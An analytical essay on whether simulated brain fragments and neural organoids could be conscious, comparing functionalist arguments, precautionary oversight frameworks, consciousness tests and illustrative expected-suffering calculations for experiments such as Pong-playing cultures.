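In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma argue that calling something a simulation does not show that it lacks consciousness. Their main result is that if experience depends only on a system's internal causal organisation, then any system with the same organisation has the same experience. Their standard for "the same" is strict enough to exclude a table that lists the right output for every input, because disturbing the table's parts would not have the effects that disturbing a brain has.

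Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the result follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is useful because critics must then name what a simulation is missing. Biological naturalists can answer "metabolism", but then they need to explain what metabolism contributes to experience. Kanai and Ma object to integrated information theory on the grounds that treating transistors as the basic units is itself an outsider's choice. They also question the theory's rule that only one level of a system can be conscious. Without that rule, a simulation might be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whether or not it is conscious at the level of its transistors.

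No simulation matches tissue perfectly, so they add a version for approximate copies:

$$\text{difference in experience} \le L \times \text{difference in organisation}$$

*L* measures how sensitive experience is to small changes in organisation. If *L* is 2 and the organisation differs by 0.1, the experience differs by at most 0.2. But nobody knows *L*, or how to measure either difference, so developers cannot yet use the formula to judge whether a model is good enough.

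Developers also have a burden of proof. Under functionalism, a brain simulation is a candidate for consciousness only if it includes the processes that consciousness depends on. Nobody has established which processes those are, and many existing models reduce each neuron to a single voltage.

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, assessed AI systems against several neuroscientific theories, on the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Researchers could assess a simulated brain fragment in the same way, and their conclusions would depend on the same assumption.

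### Fleming's criticism of the *Nature* article

Fleming, one of Butlin's co-authors, objects to the way Seth, Block and Tononi separate intelligence from consciousness. They define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that any measurable ability counts as intelligence. Under that definition, an ability could never count as evidence of consciousness, however closely it resembled something that consciousness does in humans. Fleming concludes that they have ruled out AI consciousness by argument rather than by experiment.

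Research on humans compares conscious with unconscious processing and links consciousness to functions such as monitoring one's own mental states. Fleming thinks it is an empirical question whether these functions need biological detail. Even if they do, it is unclear why engineers could never reproduce that detail in silicon.

Fleming is right that a definition should not make functional evidence irrelevant. But "ruled out" is too strong, because the article's other two arguments do not depend on that definition, and Fleming's post deliberately focuses on the one that does. The criticism also gives little reason to think that current simulated fragments are conscious, because playing Pong or following a fly is not one of the functions that researchers have linked to consciousness in people.

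Fleming also suggests that moral status might depend on biological features such as frailty and the need to maintain a stable internal state, even if machines come to share the functions we associate with consciousness. A living culture would then have a stronger claim to protection than a simulation that did everything the culture does. But frailty alone cannot be enough, because bacteria are frail too.

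### What a simulation usually leaves out

Living tissue in a dish has several features that most simulations lack, and each omission affects the welfare question differently.

- **Metabolism.** Living neurons need energy, and their firing changes when it runs low. If experience depends on metabolism itself, a model without it has none. For a functionalist, the omission matters only if energy supply affects the relevant activity.
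- **Glia.** These support cells help to control the chemicals around neurons. Leaving them out can make the simulated firing less accurate, which weakens any inference from the tissue.
- **Chemical signalling.** Dopamine and nitric oxide spread through tissue as well as acting at single synapses. This may matter especially for valence. A developer also cannot test whether a simulated opioid calms a pain circuit if the model has no opioid receptors.
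- **Self-maintenance.** Cells maintain themselves, whereas a computer depends on technicians. Developers could make simulated neurons stop working when a simulated energy supply ran out, but the program would still not be rebuilding the machine it runs on. Seth would therefore not count it as alive.

Adding these processes would make a simulation more useful to researchers and, for functionalists, a more plausible candidate for experience. Seth sees a tension, because needing fine biological detail suggests that something other than computation matters. But the detail might be needed simply because the computation is complicated.

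### What a simulation makes possible

Developers can record every voltage and connection in a simulation at every step, whereas DishBrain's chip could record from only a small fraction of a culture's cells at once. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* that structure and activity may be the only evidence available for organoids, which cannot respond and have no history of responding. Full recording provides far more of this evidence, but researchers still need a theory that identifies which patterns matter.

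A developer can also pause a simulation, inspect it and decide whether to continue. This lowers the risk, because software could stop a run as soon as its activity resembled recordings from an animal in pain. No one can hold a culture in exactly the same state. Pausing probably would not harm the simulation, since nothing stored in it changes during the gap. The main danger is that someone could save a bad state and restart it repeatedly. Seth instead uses such gaps to distinguish algorithms from experience. An algorithm stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, whereas experience seems to flow continuously.

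A developer could start two exact copies of a simulation from the same state, with the same random numbers, and give only one a signal after a miss. Any later difference between them would be due to the signal. The DishBrain team needed hundreds of sessions to compare types of feedback in noisy tissue. Copying could provide the same evidence in fewer runs.

Developers may do more runs on a simulation because each one takes few resources. The search for good CL1 settings took thousands of hours with living cultures. With enough computers, a developer could test every combination of settings at once, each on a separate copy. An automated search might also spend a long time on harmful settings with nobody watching. Kanai and Ma hold that two separate systems with the relevant organisation contain two instances of the process, so on their view each copy would add to the possible suffering.

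### Risk per run and across many copies

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a feedback signal on a piece of tissue and on a simulation of it. Each session lasts an hour. The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works:

- There is a 1% chance that the tissue suffers throughout a session.
- There is a 10% chance that the right organisation in ordinary software is enough for experience.
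- If it is enough, there is a 50% chance that this simulation is accurate enough to suffer whenever the tissue would.

The chance that one run contains suffering is then:

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$$

That is one in 2,000, or a twentieth of the risk for the tissue. Multiplying by the number of hour-long sessions gives the expected hours of suffering:

| System | Sessions | Chance for each session | Expected hours of suffering |
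|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Simulation | 1 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| Tissue | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Simulation | 400 | 0.05% | 0.2 |
| Simulation | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 |

If doubt about whether software can have experiences makes each simulated run one-twentieth as worrying as a session with living tissue, then 400 runs carry the same total expected harm as 20 sessions, and 10,000 runs carry 25 times as much.

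The 10,000 runs use the same model on the same kind of hardware, so if they are nearly identical, either almost all of them contain suffering or none do. The laboratory is therefore taking a one-in-2,000 chance of about 10,000 hours of suffering, rather than producing about five runs that contain suffering. Adding copies increases the harm if functionalism is true, but doesn't make functionalism more likely. Treating the runs as independent would wrongly give a 99.3% chance that at least one of them contains suffering.

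The multiplication is also valid only if the tissue's 1% chance is the same whichever theory is right, and it might not be. If someone worries about an immature organoid only because of integrated information theory, none of that worry should carry over to a simulation on an ordinary computer.

The 10% is the hardest number to estimate. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* suggests that at most a third of philosophers accept or lean towards computational functionalism, but 70% of 582 AI researchers in a 2024 survey cited in *AI and Consciousness* expected AI consciousness by 2100. These figures make 10% look reasonable as an illustration, though neither is a probability that software can be conscious.

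If the chance were one in a million instead, matching the 20 sessions with tissue would take 40 million runs. Someone that confident might reasonably ignore the simulation's welfare, but the evidence does not seem to justify such confidence. Seth acknowledges that the biological case could be "wrong altogether".

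## Where precautionary rules would place the step

Laboratories have to decide which experiments need review without knowing whether tissue or software can have experiences. Several groups have proposed rules or warning signs for organoids. Most of these depend much more on an organoid's size, maturity and complexity than on whether it receives feedback from an environment.

### Warning signs in the organoid guidelines

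The 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which many laboratories follow, sort research by how much review it needs, from reporting alone to prohibition. The society saw no biological evidence that brain organoids were conscious or could perceive pain, so it did not ask for specialised review of them. It did tell researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids matured for longer or as laboratories joined several together, but it did not list connecting an organoid to a game as a warning sign.

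In November 2025, Arlotta, Pașca and 15 other scientists published a commentary calling for worldwide oversight. One of them, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun, told The New York Times that he worried about large arrays of organoids built for computing, which might spontaneously gain some features of a human brain. He considers today's assembloids, including the one that models the pain pathway, too simple to suffer. He would be more concerned about assembloids with memory and "a continuity of experience", because a larger one might remember pain signals and dread their return.

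Memory is a poor test of whether a system is conscious, though it could make suffering worse. In The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, a panel unanimously agreed that organoids are not conscious, using definitions that involve creating and retaining memories. By that standard, the connected organoids in Tokyo, whose responses changed over two weeks, would look like better candidates for consciousness than a patient with severe amnesia who is talking to a doctor.

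A few days after the commentary appeared, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met in 2025 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. The conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that participants thought current organoids were unlikely to be sentient. Organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers consider essential. Unless transplanted, they also have no sense organs, no way to act on the world and no internal environment to regulate.

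The participants suggested defining "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would require ethical review instead of a simple report, but they did not adopt a rule. They also suggested tracking sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs that an organoid represents its own internal state. Of these, responses to stimuli come closest to a feedback trigger, but an open-loop system can respond too. Sustained rhythms would be a bad trigger for simulations, since two equations are enough to produce them.

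Some participants wanted to compare organoids with animals that show evidence of sentience. The largest organoids discussed at the meeting have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that small systems feel nothing. But a threshold of a million neurons would give strange results for simulations, because it would include CerebroSim, whose individual connections come from a program, and exclude a copy of a fruit fly's entire brain.

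China issued national guidelines in 2025. Long and Han (2026), in *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids modeling*, describe them as the first unified national rules of their kind. They highlight requirements to check for consciousness with several kinds of measurement, to limit the proportion of human cells in chimeras (animals that contain human cells), and never to implant embryo models. None of these three requirements makes feedback or a body the trigger for precautions. Using several kinds of measurement is sensible, because a neural rhythm or a game score can easily mislead when it is the only evidence.

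The Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, whose consensus paper Ishida and colleagues published in April 2026, pays more attention to links with machines. The group warns that combining organoids with AI could produce hybrids with unpredictable abilities, and that existing guidelines may be inadequate for them. It treats this as a reason to plan ahead but does not make a closed loop a fixed trigger. It also argues that flat cultures and organoids differ by degree. That argument is mainly a warning against treating organoids as special, but it also implies that if an organoid playing Pong deserved review, a flat culture playing Pong could not be exempted just because it is flat.

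Leaving feedback out of the triggers creates some tension. If missing senses and muscles are a reason for reassurance, as they were at Asilomar, supplying them should remove some of that reassurance. But it need not remove much, because an organoid's lack of a body is also a sign that much else is missing. In animals, a feedback loop through a body comes with a brainstem, hormones, needs and a long period of development. Adding a game paddle supplies the loop but none of these.

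### Birch's sentience candidates

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers a way to decide on precautions without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Systems that fall short but raise serious questions can be "investigation priorities", which call for research before protection.

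Birch proposed a more specific test, the "brainstem rule", in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2023). Under this rule, an organoid becomes a candidate if it has a functioning brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. He notes that brain-dead humans are widely agreed not to be sentient, and that current organoids also lack a functioning brainstem. If researchers created candidates, he thinks a moratorium or ban on that type of organoid might be appropriate. An alternative would be to weigh each experiment's harms against its benefits, as committees do for animal research.

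The rule is attractive because people with opposing theories can accept it. Those who think the brainstem produces basic feelings would expect an organoid with a working brainstem to be sentient. Those who think the cortex produces them usually agree that the cortex needs the brainstem to keep it awake, so they can treat a working brainstem as an early warning. The rule also fits the evidence from hemispherotomy, where cortex disconnected from the brainstem fell into a sleep-like state. But it identifies only some of the candidates for sentience, since other evidence could still make a case for an organoid that fails it.

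Two neuroscientists have recently argued more strongly for the brainstem. Dolan (2026) reports in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* that electrical stimulation of the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. The neuroscientists take this as a sign that raw consciousness arises in the brainstem. The observation is fairly reassuring about pain in an isolated patch of cortex. It is weaker evidence about where consciousness arises, because an electrode's current may be too crude to reproduce the pattern behind pain, and everyone in these studies had both a cortex and a brainstem that worked.

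Birch argues from consistency about emulated nervous systems. If we treat an animal as a sentience candidate because of its behaviour, we should not dismiss an emulation of its whole nervous system just because it is software, provided the emulation shows the same behaviour for the same reasons. He is much more wary of behaviour that a system could have copied from people, as language models can.

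A closed loop therefore clearly matters in Birch's approach, but mostly as a source of evidence. An emulated bee can't show that it will accept some heat for a sweeter drink unless it can approach the drink and feel the heat. That evidence would remain even if the bee were later disconnected.

A simulated patch of visual cortex has no brainstem and can't show the behaviour of a whole animal. Birch's second condition would also be hard to meet, because nobody knows which of the patch's states would be good or bad for it, so nobody can design a precaution with much confidence. The patch might be an investigation priority at most.

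### Agency and embodiment as indicators

The 2023 report by Butlin, Long and colleagues on AI consciousness gives feedback a more direct role. They drew up 14 "indicator properties", mostly from neuroscientific theories, and proposed that a system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness. Two concern agency and embodiment:

- **Agency.** The system learns from feedback and selects its outputs to pursue goals, especially by responding flexibly when goals compete.
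- **Embodiment.** The system models how its outputs affect its inputs, and uses that model in perception or control.

Neither requires a living body, so a program that controls a virtual animal could have both. The embodiment indicator requires the system to model the effects of a closed loop, not just to be part of one. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, develops the method further and treats indicators as evidence that should shift our confidence, not as a threshold to meet.

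DishBrain does less well against these two indicators than one might expect:

| Part of the indicator | Evidence from DishBrain | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from feedback | Rallies lengthened slightly within a session | Yes, weakly |
| Selects outputs to pursue a goal | Firing moved the paddle, but experimenters chose the goal and software interpreted the firing | Doubtful |
| Responds flexibly to competing goals | There was only one goal | No |
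| Models how outputs affect inputs | A simple timing rule might explain much of the learning without a model | Not shown |
| Uses the model in perception or control | Nobody tested this | Not shown |

Kagan and colleagues might dispute the fourth row, since under the free energy principle a culture counts as having a model of its surroundings. But almost anything that adapts would also count, which would make the indicator very easy to meet.

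An experiment could look for a more demanding kind of model. Many animals respond less to changes they cause themselves. A cricket's nervous system, for example, dampens its hearing while it chirps. Researchers could record a change in the pulses that a culture caused by moving its paddle, play the same change back later, and compare the culture's two responses. If the culture consistently responded less to the change when it had caused it, it would probably be using information about its own output.

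A neuron culture easily meets the opening words of the agency indicator, which concern learning from feedback, but it meets little else. Networks of 100 simulated neurons and severed spinal cords meet those words too. This counts against using "learns from feedback" by itself as a trigger for precautions, but not against the whole set of indicators, because Butlin and colleagues never claimed that any one of them was enough.

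Bayne, Seth and colleagues point out in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that a test's specificity, meaning how rarely it gives a positive result for something that isn't conscious, can change from one population to another. Following a command is a very reliable sign of consciousness in a patient but may not be in some AI systems. Similarly, learning from feedback might be useful for comparing animals but almost useless for comparing dishes of neurons, where simple plasticity produces it.

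The culture's learning should still count as weak evidence. Flexible choices between competing goals would be stronger evidence, particularly if the culture had not trained on those exact choices. Developers could build such behaviour into a simulated fragment, so they would need to check whether it came from the copied circuit or the added software.

### Tests that do not depend on playing a game

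In November 2026 Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France proposed an experimental framework in *Neuron* for testing whether organoids are conscious. Melloni, who attended the Asilomar meeting, doesn't think present organoids are conscious. But she says the technology is developing so quickly that conscious organoids are conceivable in future, so researchers should work out now how to test for consciousness (Weiler 2026, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*). She and colleagues also support an international body to regulate organoid research.

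Tests for humans show how much of this work could proceed without feedback. Bayne and colleagues review seven proposed tests, most of them for people who cannot respond normally. The table lists these tests and adds whether each needs a closed loop and whether a developer could run it on a simulated patch of cortex.

| Test | What counts as a positive result | Closed loop needed? | Possible on a simulated patch? |
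|---|---|---|---|
| Command following | Brain activity shows the person imagining tennis or a walk at home when asked | No | No, it needs language |
| Narrative comprehension | Brain activity follows a film's story as a healthy person's does | No | No, it needs many regions |
| Sniffing | Sniffs change with pleasant and unpleasant smells | Yes, through the body | No, it needs a nose and breathing |
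| Response to a magnetic pulse | The brain's response is as complex as in responsive people | No | Yes |
| Global effect | The brain detects a break in a pattern that spans several sequences of sounds | No | Yes, with suitable input |
| Unlimited associative learning | The system links new, complex stimuli across a delay and can revise their value | Not always | Only if the patch can learn and something has value for it |
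| AI consciousness test | An isolated AI spontaneously uses ideas about inner experience | No | No, it needs language |

Only the sniffing test clearly depends on a loop through a body. The best test for a simulated patch is probably the pulse test. In people, researchers turn the brain's response into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each part of the cortex and a column for each moment, and measure how far software can compress it. The grid compresses well if only one area responds or if every area does the same thing. In people who are awake or dreaming, the response is widespread and varied, so the grid compresses badly.

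In tissue or a person, researchers have to average the responses to many pulses to separate them from other activity. A developer could measure the response almost perfectly by giving the pulse to one of two identical copies of a patch and comparing the two. The result would be harder to interpret, because a randomly wired network might also give a response that is hard to compress.

Drugs provide another possible check. UCLA Health's *Stem cell-derived brain models offer a new window into how anesthesia works* reports that human assembloids can reproduce the main electrical changes seen in people under general anaesthesia. This does not show that the assembloids lost consciousness. If they were never conscious, the signals changed without any change in experience, and a test based on those signals would be misleading for tissue.

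Researchers can partly check a test on unresponsive patients by seeing who later recovers, but an organoid will never report what it felt. Bayne and colleagues suggest starting with difficult human cases, such as infants and patients with brain injuries, and later extending the tests to animals, AI and organoids. This order is sound, but a well-supported test for organoids or simulations could be a long way off. Until then, precautions will have to rely on weaker evidence.

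### One simulated patch in three experiments

Suppose a laboratory simulates a patch of mouse visual cortex with 52,000 neurons. It has no brainstem and no copied pain circuits. The laboratory plans three experiments, each with 1,000 sessions of 20 minutes:

1. **Noise.** The patch receives random input that nothing it does can change.
2. **Game.** The patch controls a Pong paddle. A missed ball bounces back and play continues.
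3. **Penalty.** The game is the same except that each miss brings four seconds of random pulses, as in DishBrain, and the connections can change.

The organoid guidelines don't apply to software. The table shows what would follow if the laboratory used them anyway. It also includes the approaches that do cover simulations.

| Framework | Noise | Game | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR (2021) | No specialised review | No specialised review | No specialised review |
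| Suggestions at Asilomar | Track size and rhythms | Also track responses, with possible review | Same as for the game |
| China (2025) | Several consciousness measures | Same | Same |
| Asia Pacific working group | Precautions in proportion to the evidence, so very few | Reassess if new abilities appear | Reassess if new abilities appear |
| Birch | Not a candidate | Not a candidate | Not a candidate, but perhaps worth investigating |
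| Butlin and colleagues | Neither indicator | Loop present, but no sign of a model | Part of the agency indicator, if the patch learns |

Butlin and colleagues' indicators are a way to assess evidence, so they do not require any particular precaution. Doubts about whether software can have experiences would remove even the modest demands of the precautionary rules. Fleming quotes Seth, Block and Tononi's recommendation that researchers assume by default that AI is not conscious and not treat it as conscious. That default would require no precautions for the patch in any of the experiments.

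A new rule that applied only to penalties, the seemingly obvious place for one, could miss most of the harm. Each miss brings four seconds of random pulses. A culture in DishBrain averaged 69 rallies per session, so a patch that played equally well would receive 69 × 4 = 276 seconds of pulses, or 23% of the session. In the noise experiment, the patch receives random input for the whole session. If the pulses have the same strength and are bad for the patch in themselves, the noise experiment is more than four times as bad as the penalty experiment.

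The penalty might be worse than random pulses because the patch can learn what comes before it. Hyun's worry about dread would then apply, whereas random pulses follow nothing in particular and so can't be anticipated. That is a reason to look for activity that predicts the penalty, such as a consistent change just before a miss. Prediction alone wouldn't be enough for dread, since a thermostat with a timer can also predict a cold night.

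The easiest precautions would change the signal. The laboratory could shorten the pulses from four seconds to one, which would cut the third experiment's total from about 77 hours to 19. It could instead replace the pulses with silence, but DishBrain's cultures did not improve significantly without the random pulses, so the laboratory might lose the learning it wanted to study. A short pilot would show whether that happened.

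Other precautions cost staff time. Suppose a neuroscientist spends two days checking which circuits the patch contains and how it responds to the pulses, at a cost of $1,500. Take the invented one-in-2,000 chance of suffering from the earlier comparison with living tissue, which is probably too high for visual cortex. The 77 hours of pulses then carry an expected 0.038 hours of suffering. Even if the check led the laboratory to remove all of the pulses, it would cost:

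$$\frac{\$1{,}500}{0.038\ \text{hours}} \approx \$39{,}000 \text{ per expected hour of suffering avoided}$$

That cost is hard to justify for one project when the same money could improve the lives of animals that almost certainly suffer. But if 1,000 laboratories ran the same experiment on the same patch and shared one check, the cost would fall to about $39 per hour. Whoever releases a model should check its circuits once and publish the result, and laboratories should repeat the check only when they add regions or a new kind of signal. Under the reasoning behind Birch's rule, connecting the patch to a simulated brainstem would justify a new review, but changing the game from Pong to Doom would not.

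Precautions can also do harm by delaying useful work. Patient advocates at the 2025 Asilomar Conference wanted strong oversight but did not want organoid research to slow down, and the working groups there agreed that any system should be simple and place little burden on researchers. If reviewing a simulation took months, a laboratory might run the experiment on living mice instead, under a procedure it already knew. The rule would then protect software that probably feels nothing at the expense of animals that can feel pain.
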